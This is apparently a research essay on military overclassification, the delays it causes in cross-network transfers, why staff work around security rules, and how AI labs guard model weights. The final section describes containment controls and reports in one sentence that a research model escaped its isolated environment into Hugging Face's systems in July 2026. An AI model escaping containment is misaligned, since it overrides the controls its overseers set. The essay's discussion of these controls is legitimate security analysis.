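Marking a document too low may cause a spill, which leads to an inquiry and possibly the loss of a clearance. If the marking is too high, other people have to wait, but the author probably never hears about it. Justice Department staff told their inspector general that they would "err on the side of caution", and some noted that overclassifying had no consequences. The governing executive order, however, requires authors who are in doubt to choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified.

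The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 allows agencies to pay cash awards for accurate classification. The 13 inspectors general whose work CIGIE summarized found no agency that had paid one. They also reported no sanctions for marking information too high or too low, so the penalty for marking too low seems to come mainly from any spill that follows.

Readers can challenge a marking, but few do. In a 2016 survey of 1,988 derivative classifiers at the Department of Defense, 83 percent knew that policy encouraged challenges, but only 135 (about 7 percent) said they had made one, even informally. Some of the others may never have seen a doubtful marking, though such markings were probably common, since 60 percent of 129 classifiers in the 2013 review had seen similar information marked at different levels. Someone who needs one paragraph today has little reason to start a dispute that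 may take weeks.

The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining senior leaders at agencies that habitually overclassify, and rewarding staff who successfully challenge classification decisions in good faith. The rewards would be easier to introduce, because fines would require a reliable measure of how much each agency overclassifies, and no such measure exists.

The Defense Department has been slow to make even modest reforms. Its Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) found that the department had fully carried out only two of 13 recommendations from three years earlier. The department had ordered its components to check whether each position with original classification authority still needed it, but 87 of the 106 security managers surveyed said their organizations had not done so.

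### Estimates from 0 to 50 percent

The 2010 law required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. The first five rows of the table come from CIGIE's summary of those evaluations, and the last two come from GAO.

| Agency and review | Rate | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, first review | 23 of 220 documents (10%) | Misclassified or overclassified documents |
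| State, first review | 1 of 34 (3%) | Overclassified documents |
| Agency for International Development, first review | 0 of 21 | Overclassified documents |
| Transportation, second review | 7.5% and 3.5% | Estimates of overclassification in two components |
| Energy, second review | 17 of 232 (7%) | "Major errors", including overclassification and wrong declassification instructions |
| Defense, GAO review of 2006 | 29 of 111 (26%) | Documents whose classification GAO questioned |
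| Defense, testimony of 2004 | 50% | A deputy under secretary's opinion |

The rates differ partly because the reviewers measured different things. The deputy under secretary estimated how much information "may be overclassified", and explicitly included Top Secret markings where Secret would do. The inspectors general used a working definition that also covered information classified at too high a level, but the Federation of American Scientists objected in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that no definition was generally accepted. The Federation thought the Defense Department's inspector general had mainly checked whether staff followed the procedure, rather than whether the information deserved protection. A review of that kind will miss a correctly marked document that contains nothing worth protecting.

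GAO's 26 percent is the share of documents it had doubts about, and some of those doubts may have had good answers. Most of its questions were about similar information marked differently within one document, or about whether the information met the criteria for classification at all. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had similar doubts about parts of a scientific report until the agency's security office satisfactorily explained the threat. GAO also warned that its result, based on documents from five offices, did not represent the whole department.

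The choice of documents can also affect the result. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* report on the Department of Energy, a companion to its report on defense, examined the department's own inspections. At some sites inspectors could pick any document, but at others they saw only collections that site officials had chosen in advance. Officials who know that inspectors are coming have a reason to choose files with few errors.

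Some samples are also too small to show a difference between agencies. If 10 percent of the State Department's documents were overclassified, a random sample of 34 would contain at most one overclassified document about 13 percent of the time.

The inspectors' figures are better evidence than the 50 percent estimate because they come from reviews of actual documents. The Defense Department's figures are probably too low if its reviewers mostly checked procedure. Marking errors of all kinds were far more common than overclassification. They affected 70 percent of the Defense Department's documents in the first review, but many were missing names or dates, which would not have changed which network a file belonged on.

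### How a wrong marking leads to a transfer

Overclassification creates a need for a transfer only if it puts a file on a higher network than its contents require. A Confidential report marked Secret stays on SIPRNet, where it belongs anyway. A Secret report marked Top Secret may have to stay on JWICS, so a planner on SIPRNet can't read it without a transfer. An unclassified schedule marked Secret can't go to a trucking contractor until someone with the authority changes the marking.

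Correct marking would save that last step, but the schedule would still be on SIPRNet. Suppose users on NIPRNet need 300 unclassified files a day that staff wrote on SIPRNet, 30 of them wrongly marked Secret. Marking those 30 correctly would leave staff with 30 fewer markings to dispute and change, but all 300 files would still have to cross. If staff could write half of the files on NIPRNet instead, they would avoid 150 transfers a day. At ten minutes of staff time each, that would save 25 hours a day.

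SIPRNet users may also need some of those 150 files. If they need 100, the total number of transfers falls by only 50. This is still useful, because the new transfers go from low to high and don't risk disclosure.

The saving also depends on where the author's information is. An officer who prepares a delivery schedule from logistics data on NIPRNet can easily write it there. If the schedule depends on a Secret plan, though, an officer who starts on NIPRNet would have to retype information from the higher network without any check, instead of sending the schedule through an inspected transfer. A manager who ordered everyone to start on the lower network could therefore improve the transfer figures while making security worse.

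Better marking might even increase transfers for a while. Users who see a Secret marking may assume that the file cannot be transferred and never ask for it. If the file were accurately marked as unclassified, some would ask. The extra transfers would suggest that people were getting information they had previously done without.

Nobody appears to have published the share of transfers that overclassification causes, or the share of files that could have been created on a lower network. Officials have offered plenty of opinions about its general effect on work. In Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024), John Plumb, then the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, worried about overclassification that "hampers our ability to get work done". He was discussing special access programs, which restrict information to named people,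 even among those with clearances. Files from these programs can be hard to share even between two people on the same network, so his complaint is only partly about transfers between networks.

### The October 2026 memorandum

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg issued a memorandum ordering a trial of automated classification. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that "impede interoperability" and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes".

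The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The memorandum put the secretary of the Air Force in charge and called for a small-scale deployment to start within six months (by early April 2027). A rollout was apparently under way by November 24, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

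An August notice to industry gave more of the reasoning. It described hundreds of officials with original classification authority using old software, which led to outdated documents, high error rates and frequent overclassification. It also mentioned a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Even if people kept making the decisions, a good reference would let an author look up the current rule for a subject instead of hunting for a guide or copying an old marking. ACME might also weaken the incentive to mark too high, since an author who followed its advice would have a defense if the marking later proved too low.

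For transfers, the timing of that advice matters most. Authors who learn from ACME that a subject is unclassified before they begin can write on NIPRNet. If ACME only checks a finished file on SIPRNet, the marking may improve, but the file will still need a transfer.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both kinds of marking error and help information move faster. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster than people do. If the department used ACME on the whole paper backlog and the tool got 2 percent of pages wrong, it would mismark 2.8 million pages. People would make such mistakes slowly enough for colleagues to catch some. But if one faulty rule caused most of the errors, the department could correct the rule and rerun the tool.

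The department didn't immediately tell reporters which AI models the trial would use. If developers train a model on old documents and treat their markings as correct, it may learn to overclassify as people did. If they overcorrect, it may mark secrets as unclassified, and a guard that relies on the label could release them. The trial should therefore count markings that are too high separately from those that are too low, because a single accuracy figure could hide an increase in markings that are too low.

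### Harmless facts in combination

Files that are each marked accurately can still reveal a secret when combined. For example, truck arrival times can together show when a brigade intends to move. Wallin warned that a faster system could release such pieces of information more quickly.

This is a serious objection to moving work onto NIPRNet, because the move would put more of the pieces where a single intruder could collect them. People who review files one at a time are unlikely to notice a revealing combination. With 150 files there are 11,175 possible pairs, and the revealing combination may involve three or more files.

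Classifying every piece is a poor remedy, though, because nearly any fact about a military unit could help someone who had enough other facts. The executive order lets officials classify a compilation while leaving its individual items unclassified. The department could keep the brigade's full schedule on SIPRNet and give each trucking contractor only its own arrival times. Officials would still have to decide which collections are sensitive, and a tool that can compare thousands of files might identify them better than a person.

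### Caution as insurance

The other defense of overclassification is that authors should choose the higher marking when in doubt, because a needless marking wastes some time, while a leaked plan can get people killed.

The argument works for documents that few people need. Suppose an author thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a document contains something whose disclosure would do $1 million of damage, and a 5 percent chance that an adversary would get the document if it were unclassified. Marking it Secret then avoids an expected loss of $500. If the marking takes half an hour from each of two colleagues, at $60 an hour, it costs $60 and is well worth it. With 20 colleagues it costs $600, which is more than the loss it avoids.

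These numbers are invented, and a secret whose exposure could kill people would justify much more delay. But the delay falls on the people who need the document, and the author usually doesn't know how many of them there are. So authors will tend to overclassify, even when their estimate of the danger is reasonable. The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises the president on declassification, lists overclassification and the need for more standardization as its focus for 2025 in its *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Common standards would help authors judge the danger, but authors would also need to know who is waiting for the document.

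## Why people go around security rules

A planner who needs a wrongly marked document can dispute the marking, which may take weeks, or get the information some other way. Researchers have studied choices like this mainly in companies and hospitals, where staff can describe the rules they break without revealing secrets. Nobody seems to have studied cross-domain guard users this way, so the findings apply to military transfers only by analogy.

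### A limited budget of effort

The influential paper *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two major commercial organizations about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The answers suggested that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits they expect from complying, both for themselves and for the organization. The compliance budget is the limited effort a person will put into following security rules before starting to skip them.

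Sasse writes in the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that a security task takes physical and mental effort and can delay the worker's main task, make it fail or force a restart. The worker weighs these burdens against the risk of a penalty and the organization's possible losses of money and reputation. For the logistics officer, exporting the file takes effort, the file is delayed while it waits in the reviewer's inbox, and a rejection forces a restart.

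According to Sasse, the burden a user perceives matters more than the burden an observer would measure. An officer who waited a day for a transfer last month may therefore avoid the guard even if it now takes ten minutes.

The effort of following security rules also adds up across tasks. CyBOK's *Human Factors*, a chapter that Sasse co-wrote for a cybersecurity reference work, explains that people become more likely to bypass security as the day goes on. Suppose an officer will spend at most 30 minutes a day on security. Logins and other chores take 12 minutes, and each transfer takes five minutes of effort. The officer can send three files by the approved route, but a fourth would bring the total to 32 minutes. If the effort per file doubles to ten minutes, the officer has time for only one approved transfer. With four files to send, the officer would then use a workaround for three of them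 instead of one.

Nobody measures their effort this exactly, but the invented numbers illustrate two consequences of the theory. First, small changes matter a great deal near the threshold. Cutting the original five minutes per transfer to four would bring all four files within the budget. Second, a rule unrelated to transfers can also cause workarounds. If a new login procedure took ten extra minutes a day, the officer's budget would cover one five-minute transfer instead of three.

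Beautement and colleagues argued that an organization can move the threshold if it understands how its staff decide whether to comply. CyBOK recommends timing each security task before introducing it, and agreeing with managers on how much of the day staff may spend on security. Security staff can then concentrate on the behavior that matters most and automate what they can. Quick help also matters, because an employee who expects a 20-minute wait to reset a password has a reason to write it down.

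Seventeen interviews can show the reasons people give, but not where the threshold lies or whether compliance drops sharply there. The theory also becomes circular if the only evidence that an officer's budget ran out is that the officer used a disc. A fair test would measure the officer's workload first and then predict when the officer would use a disc.

### Weariness with security

The US standards agency NIST studied what sounds like a similar problem in *Security Fatigue*, by Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues (NIST, 2016). *Security Fatigue* drew on 40 semistructured interviews about people's online activities and their views of computer security, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *NIST study* (2016). The participants were in their 20s to 60s and held various jobs. Theofanos told Security Magazine that the team had not been looking for fatigue but found an "overwhelming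 feeling of weariness" throughout the data.

The team connected this weariness with decision fatigue, the tiredness that comes from making too many choices. Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* quotes the team's conclusion that fatigue brings "a sense of resignation and a loss of control". According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Survey Suggests Online Users Suffer from Security Fatigue*, many participants also felt hopeless about protecting their data when even large organizations suffered attacks, and thought a bank or retailer should be responsible for protecting it.

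Unlike the compliance budget, which describes a trade-off, security fatigue is a state of mind. An officer making a trade-off may skip a ten-minute transfer but will still lock the computer, because locking it takes a second. A weary officer may neglect both. The remedies also differ. A warning that takes five seconds to read and appears 40 times a day uses only 200 seconds of a compliance budget, but it requires 40 decisions. The NIST team therefore recommended reducing the number of security decisions and making the right choice simpler.

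*Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among security workers, cites research by Hong, Kim and Roh, who found that work overload raises job stress, which in turn worsens security behavior. People could therefore make more careless transfers in a busy week, even if the cross-domain guard worked as well as ever.

The evidence for fatigue is fairly thin, particularly for workplaces. The interviews covered shopping and banking as well as computer use at work. According to BreachExchange's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, they took place in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania between January and March 2011, which was more than five years before the study appeared. The interviewers hadn't set out to study fatigue, so they probably didn't prompt people to complain of it, but they also had no prepared scale for measuring it. NIST planned to interview security professionals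 and employees who handle personal information, and these groups would be a closer match for military staff.

Later researchers have refined the idea more than they have tested it. *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (2026), a review, describes a four-component model that separates weariness with advice from weariness with actions, and attitudes from mental exhaustion. It warns that methods of this kind rely on perceived rather than actual behavior. A person who reports being tired of passwords may still follow every rule.

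### Staff who invent their own safeguards

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) describes what employees at an energy company did when they ran out of patience with security rules. It drew on 126 interviews with employees in the United States and Britain. Half the employees shared passwords so that colleagues could get into systems quickly, because changing someone's permissions "would take ages". 53 percent had used personal, unencrypted flash drives to share data they thought was sensitive.

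The researchers then surveyed 1,256 employees. In one scenario, a group had to share a large volume of files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them and would need about a week to get it. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6 percent, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. The same respondents rated this the second riskiest option, with a severity of four out of five. In written comments, most described missing the deadline as a definite, severe harm and the security breach as only a potential one.

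Each scenario offered only non-compliant choices, so that 32.6 percent does not estimate how many employees would break the rule. Random picks among the four options would have given each one 25 percent. Still, many staff responding to these hypothetical scenarios knowingly chose to take a serious risk to meet a deadline.

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) re-examined 118 interviews, apparently from the same company, and identified a response between obeying security rules and ignoring them. They called it shadow security, in which employees who care about security but can't follow the official policy, or think they can't, make up their own safeguards. All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many also reported trouble with the official methods.

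| What interviewees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security mechanisms blocked their main task | 53 |
| Security slowed their main task | 47 |
| They turned to practices outside the rules when blocked | 43 |
| They devised their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords they rarely used | 37 |
| They used colleagues' accounts because access took too long to set up | 13 |
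| They kept files on their laptops because the network connection was poor | 12 |

One interviewee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems and got it when he was about to leave. Another interviewee used an unencrypted flash drive and deleted the files afterwards as a sincere precaution, but a thief can often recover deleted files. The employees who wrote down passwords usually tried to protect the paper. Koelsch hoped that commanders who broke transfer policy also took precautions. This research suggests that some probably did, though perhaps not the right ones.

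Managers helped these habits spread. Twenty-nine interviewees said their managers controlled access to data, and 57 said they worked with their manager or colleagues to understand security messages. But the three managers in the sample had received no security training. A team could follow its manager's idea of good practice for years without knowing that it conflicted with policy.

The two papers should not count as separate confirmations, since they rely on largely the same interviews. Some of their figures also look very different. The first reports that half of employees shared passwords, while the second counts 13 people, or 11 percent, who used colleagues' accounts because access was slow to set up. The second category is narrower, and the first paper used only a subset of the interviews for some of its analysis, but the gap shows how much such figures depend on how researchers sort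 the answers. The interviewees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so people with strong feelings about security may have been more likely to take part.

### Hospital staff and locked computers

Hospitals are probably the closest civilian parallel to a military headquarters, because staff do urgent work under strict access rules and delay can kill someone. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security experts and IT staff.

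"Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations" concluded that workarounds are the norm and that staff often teach them to newcomers as correct practice. Whole units shared the password to a device. Clinicians disabled sensors that logged people out, or left a computer logged in as a courtesy to the next user. At one hospital, the most junior member of a team had the job of keeping everyone's sessions open.

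Small delays from automatic logouts can add up. One physician used a dictation system that locked after five minutes and took a minute to unlock. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. That would be about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes, which is possible with a five-minute timeout. But this is one person's estimate, and he may well have overestimated out of irritation.

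Permissions also cause delays when people's need for information changes faster than their access does. Trainee doctors move to a new service every 30 days, and a hospital that limits each doctor's access to their current service has to change their permissions just as often. Colleagues may still consult a doctor about a former patient whose record the doctor can no longer open. The military has a similar problem when staff change jobs or a coalition gains a member.

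Some people worked around rules because they could not follow them, not to save time. One hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on death certificates, but the thumbprint reader recognized only one doctor. That doctor signed every certificate, including those for other doctors' patients. The compliance budget can't explain this case, because the other doctors could not have complied however hard they tried. Kirlappos and colleagues also treated impossible rules as a separate cause. A unit with no guard, or with a file too large for its guard, faces the same problem, and telling its staff to be more patient won't help.

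The workarounds also caused harm. Physicians ordered drugs for the wrong patient because somebody had left another patient's record open. A hospital technician used a physician's code to create fake reports. As with the discs in Manning's office, habits that honest people adopted for convenience made it easier for someone else to misbehave.

Koppel said in the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Sociologist Tackles Electronic Health Records, Cybersecurity and Passwords* that workarounds "are almost always indications of an inefficient system, not a lazy provider". This seems fair to nurses who copy patients' barcodes to save trips to a refrigerator. But it is too generous as a general rule, because friction does not explain the fake reports or why Hegseth put launch times in a Signal chat.

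The hospital researchers set out to find workarounds and also collected stories from medical discussion lists, so they can't say what share of logins or clinicians involved one. *Ethnography of Computer Security Evasions in Healthcare Settings*, by Blythe, Koppel and colleagues, also has "Circumvention as the Norm" in its subtitle, but it comes from the same team. In both papers, the phrase is a judgment by experienced observers rather than a measured rate. The main advantage of the hospital research over the office studies is that the researchers watched people work instead of only asking them about it.

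The parallel is also limited because clinicians usually want to open a record on a system they are already entitled to use, while a transfer moves data to a system that other people can read. A nurse who leaves a screen unlocked exposes a few patients' records to someone in the building, but an officer who moves a plan to an unclassified network may expose it to a foreign intelligence service. The same delay therefore justifies fewer shortcuts in the military, even if people are just as tempted to take them.

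### Punishment and excuses

According to deterrence theory, which security researchers borrowed from criminology, people break rules less when they expect punishment to be certain, severe and swift. Suppose a shortcut saves an officer an hour, the chance of getting caught is one in 1,000, and the penalty is equivalent to 160 hours' pay. The expected penalty is 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes, so an officer who cares only about time will take the shortcut. Doubling the penalty raises the expected penalty to 19 minutes, which is still less than the hour saved. Raising the chance of detection to one in 100 raises it to 96 minutes, which is more than the hour saved and enough to deter the officer.

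The evidence suggests that punishment affects compliance with security rules, but probably not by much. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found that sanctions affect violations overall, though the result depends on the setting. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy) combined 25 studies of compliance and sorted their 105 explanatory variables into 17 categories. It found that rewards and punishment had a relatively weak link with compliance, while attitudes, norms and beliefs were important.

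Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot analyzed 95 papers and 401 variables in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*. They wrote that competing theories and inconsistent findings had made it hard to tell what drives compliance. Two studies may use the word "attitude" for different questions, so their pooled results may not measure the same thing.

Findings on individual parts of the theory don't fit the officer's calculation either. If people multiplied the severity of a penalty by the chance of getting it, both should matter. *Do it OR ELSE !* studied one organization with a strong security program. Employees who expected severe penalties were more likely to say they would follow the rules, but those who expected penalties to be certain were not. Perhaps nearly everyone there had the same idea of the chance of getting caught, which would make its effect hard to detect in a survey. Siponen, Soliman and Vance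 (2021) argue that researchers have left some of deterrence theory's basic assumptions unexamined. An obvious one is that employees know what the penalty is.

Threats also deter people less when an organization can't carry them out. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that declared any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month. In the military, a commander who enforced every transfer rule might lose the people who do the work, and staff who realize this will take the threat less seriously.

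Penalties may also fail because people justify violations to themselves. Neutralization theory, also from criminology, holds that people persuade themselves a violation is acceptable before they commit it. An employee may deny responsibility because nobody explained the rule, deny that the violation did any harm, or argue that it was necessary. Siponen and Vance (2010) tested these excuses alongside sanctions and concluded that the excuses are a compelling explanation of violations.

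A plea of necessity is hard to separate from real friction. An officer who says the guard was too slow may be making an excuse or describing a real delay, and is often doing both. The survey questions don't distinguish these well. Employees were asked whether it is acceptable to break policy if, for example, doing so causes no damage to the company. Those who say yes would be expected to be more willing to break it, but their answers don't show whether the excuse came before the temptation.

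*The impact of an employee's psychological contract breach on compliance* (2023) goes further and argues that psychological motives drive non-compliance, although most employees blame a lack of time. It found that employees who thought their employer had not met its obligations to them were less willing to follow security policies. Resentment may well be a cause in some military offices too. But the study examined trust, attitudes, fairness, norms and sanctions, and its finding that trust matters doesn't rule out lack of time as a cause.

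### Reasonable neglect and plain ignorance

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2009 that users who reject security advice may be making a sensible economic choice. According to Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, he reasoned that following advice takes time continually, while few people become victims and those who do are usually harmed only once. Suppose a precaution takes ten minutes on each of 240 working days, or 40 hours a year, and an attack would take up 100 hours of the user's time. The precaution saves time only if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack by more than 40 percentage points.

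Herley's argument is persuasive for home users, who suffer much of the harm from their own mistakes. It is weaker as a defense of breaking workplace rules, because most of the harm from a leaked military plan falls on other people. An officer could rationally save ten minutes by putting a pilot at risk. The argument still explains the officer's behavior, and it is a good reason to expect people who write rules to say what burden each rule imposes and what it prevents. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) proposed a formal method for identifying the burdens and benefits of different kinds of advice.

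Many organizations assume instead that people who break rules don't know or understand them, and respond with training. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* found that ignorance was part of the problem. Employees rarely considered that a personal flash drive could introduce malware, and some thought a Windows password protected the files on a stolen laptop. This ignorance explains why they chose unsafe shortcuts, but they usually wanted a shortcut because of their work.

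Training may not correct the ignorance either. *From Compliance to Impact* (2023), a case study of a US government agency, found that the number of employees who completed annual training was a poor measure of whether their behavior had changed. Staff clicked through the course so that their supervisors would leave them alone. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), written by University College London researchers for Bentham's Gaze, argued that time spent on training also has to come from something else. A course on transfer rules could therefore use up some of the effort that staff would have spent on following them.

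### What the theories predict for a transfer rule

The theories lead to different predictions about the same change. None of the researchers made predictions about cross-domain transfers, so those in the following table are derived from each theory's main claim, assuming everything else stays the same.

| Theory | Delay doubles | Penalties rise | A faster approved route opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance budget | More workarounds, mainly by people near their limit | Fewer, if users think the penalty is a real risk | Fewer, once users notice the lower cost |
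| Security fatigue | More lapses, including in unrelated tasks | Little change, or more resignation | Fewer only if users have fewer decisions to make |
| Deterrence | More, because the shortcut gains value | Fewer | Fewer, because the shortcut loses value |
| Self-justification | More, because necessity becomes a better excuse | Little change if the excuses still convince | Fewer, because necessity becomes a worse excuse |
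| Herley's argument | More | Fewer only if the expected penalty outweighs the time saved | Fewer |
| Lack of awareness | No change | No change, unless the warning teaches people the rule | No change until people hear of the route |

If workarounds increased after a delay doubled, only the last theory would be weakened, so an investigator would need other evidence to choose among the rest. If the compliance budget is right, staff should use more workarounds late in the day and after they are given new, unrelated security chores. Fatigue should also make people neglect tasks that take almost no time. Self-justification should show up in what people believe before they break a rule, so a survey taken only afterwards can't test it.

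A longer delay doesn't always require more effort from the user. If a reviewer takes four hours instead of two but the officer can do other work meanwhile, the extra wait uses little of the officer's compliance budget. The officer may still use a workaround because the recipient needs the file sooner. Researchers should therefore record the user's working time separately from the time until the file arrives.

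The prediction most relevant to military transfers is that longer delays lead to more workarounds, but none of these studies tested it by varying the delay. The energy company's survey described a wait of about a week and didn't give other employees the same scenario with a wait of an hour. The interviews support the claim that slow systems lead to workarounds, but they can't show whether doubling the delay adds 5 percent more workarounds or 50. Beautement, Coles and colleagues used a mathematical model to examine trade-offs in flash-drive security in *Modelling the human and technological costs and benefits*, but such a model still needs real measurements of how people respond.

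Researchers have tested the effect of penalties far more often, mostly by asking employees what they would do. According to *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, most of this work concerns moderate sanctions that would not end a career. A service member can face a court-martial or lose a clearance, so the usual results may underestimate deterrence in the military. But harsher penalties may instead make staff more careful about leaving evidence. If the penalties for using discs increased, for example, people might retype data instead.

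Some indirect evidence suggests that easier approved methods help. Nineteen of the 118 interviewees in the shadow security study said they had behaved securely because doing so took little effort or came with another part of their work. One worked in a new wing with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight. But when the survey asked what an employee without an encrypted flash drive should do, borrowing one from a colleague was less than one percentage point more popular than using an unencrypted drive. Many people may still choose the shortcut even when a safe option is fairly easy.

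*Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, likewise found that both punishment and persuasion have limits. Discipline can make people comply more slowly, and persuasion achieves little when a rule conflicts with the work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes with moderate confidence that workload and conflicting rules affect security, but cautions about self-reports, small samples and results from particular industries. Combining many surveys doesn't solve the problem with self-reports, since people may misreport their behavior in all of them.

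A military organization could run a better test. If 20 units were due to join a faster transfer service over a year, the provider could choose the order by lottery and compare the units that had joined with those still waiting. It would count authorized discs and files sent through the guard, and ask users anonymously about retyping. If disc use fell in the units that had joined, while penalties and training stayed the same in both groups, the faster route would be the likely cause.

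## Transfer rules at AI labs

Most of the research on workarounds comes from companies, so it may fit AI labs better than a military headquarters. The leading labs now restrict how their models' weights move. A weight enclave is an isolated computing environment that holds the weights and limits what may leave.

The enclave is meant to stop someone from copying the weights. They are a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the safeguards of the company that trained it. The company can't take the copy back. The thief could be an employee or an outsider who has broken into an employee's account.

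An enclave protects a model's weights, but some losses don't require access to them. A rival can collect the model's answers through the public service and use them to train its own model, which is called distillation. A customer can also persuade the model to give dangerous advice.

Staff also need to move a lot of material across the boundary. Researchers bring in code and data, and take out charts, error logs and test results. The weights have to reach the computers that serve customers. Taking something out resembles a high-to-low transfer, and bringing in a software package resembles a low-to-high one.

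### RAND's five security levels

The common vocabulary for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. It also estimates how feasible each attack would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop.

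| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Level 3 is the first level that requires defenses against insiders. An employee who copies weights to meet a deadline may use the same route as one who is stealing them, so a control against theft will also hinder the employee trying to meet a deadline.

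Some labs were far from keeping model weights in an enclave. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, but expected labs to confine them to data centers. An enclave's limits don't apply to a copy on a laptop outside it.

The strictest measures are still mostly proposals. To defend against the most capable attackers, Nevo and colleagues recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, with physical limits on outgoing bandwidth. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed a national program to reach the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at a detailed standard for that level, calls for data center rules that are "productivity-optimised" and easy to update, evidently to limit lost research time. No lab appears to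 have announced that it meets level 5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research know-how. It identifies 44 ways to attack that know-how and proposes five more levels. A company can lock up weights as a single file, but a training method is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass it on in a short conversation, learn it by looking at a screen or, unlike weights, retype it as easily as an officer can retype a delivery date.

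### Anthropic's limits on access and outbound data

Anthropic ties its security rules to what its models can do. In the policy that applied before the stricter rules took effect, a "capability threshold" determined when a model needed stronger protection, and "required safeguards" specified the standard it then had to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with the release of Claude Opus 4.

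Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls. One is two-party authorization, under which no employee can access the weights without a second person's agreement. Like a military guard that requires two reviewers, this can delay users until the second person is free. Another control allows employees' computers to run only software that the company has approved, so a researcher who wants a new tool has to ask for it first.

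The third control, a limit on outbound bandwidth, restricts how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights, without inspecting the data as a guard does. A chart or an error log is small enough to leave without a noticeable delay, but copying out the weights should take long enough for security staff to notice (2 terabytes would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second).

Most researchers would probably never notice such a limit in their daily work. It would mainly affect people with a legitimate need to move something very large, such as a team sending weights to a new data center. Anthropic hasn't published how such a team gets an exception or how long approval takes. The limit also does little to protect a training method, which may fit in a short text file.

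Anthropic called the bandwidth controls preliminary and wrote in its report on the new standard that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". The security measures were aimed at non-state attackers, which puts them below RAND's levels 4 and 5. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026), Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October 2026.

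### OpenAI's compartments and offline training

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, published in June 2024, described measures for protecting weights in its research systems. Press reports the next year described much tighter rules for staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which relies on the Financial Times, reported that internal systems stayed offline unless somebody explicitly approved a connection. Employees needed the company's permission, not a government security clearance, for each project they worked on. While OpenAI was developing the model o1 under the name Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues whom the company had also admitted to the project.

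Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that staff needed fingerprint scans to enter some offices, and that the company kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers. These changes followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Offline computers protect weights and unpublished methods, but they would not have stopped distillation.

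In July 2026 a research model got out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since designed its isolation to contain models as well as keep thieves out.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sorts the rules by type of work. Any job that runs model-written or other untrusted code needs a stronger sandbox, an isolated space with few permissions. Riskier jobs also need to be isolated from the internet, so that one compromised job or supporting service can't open a connection to it. The strictest rules cover cybersecurity work and anything involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

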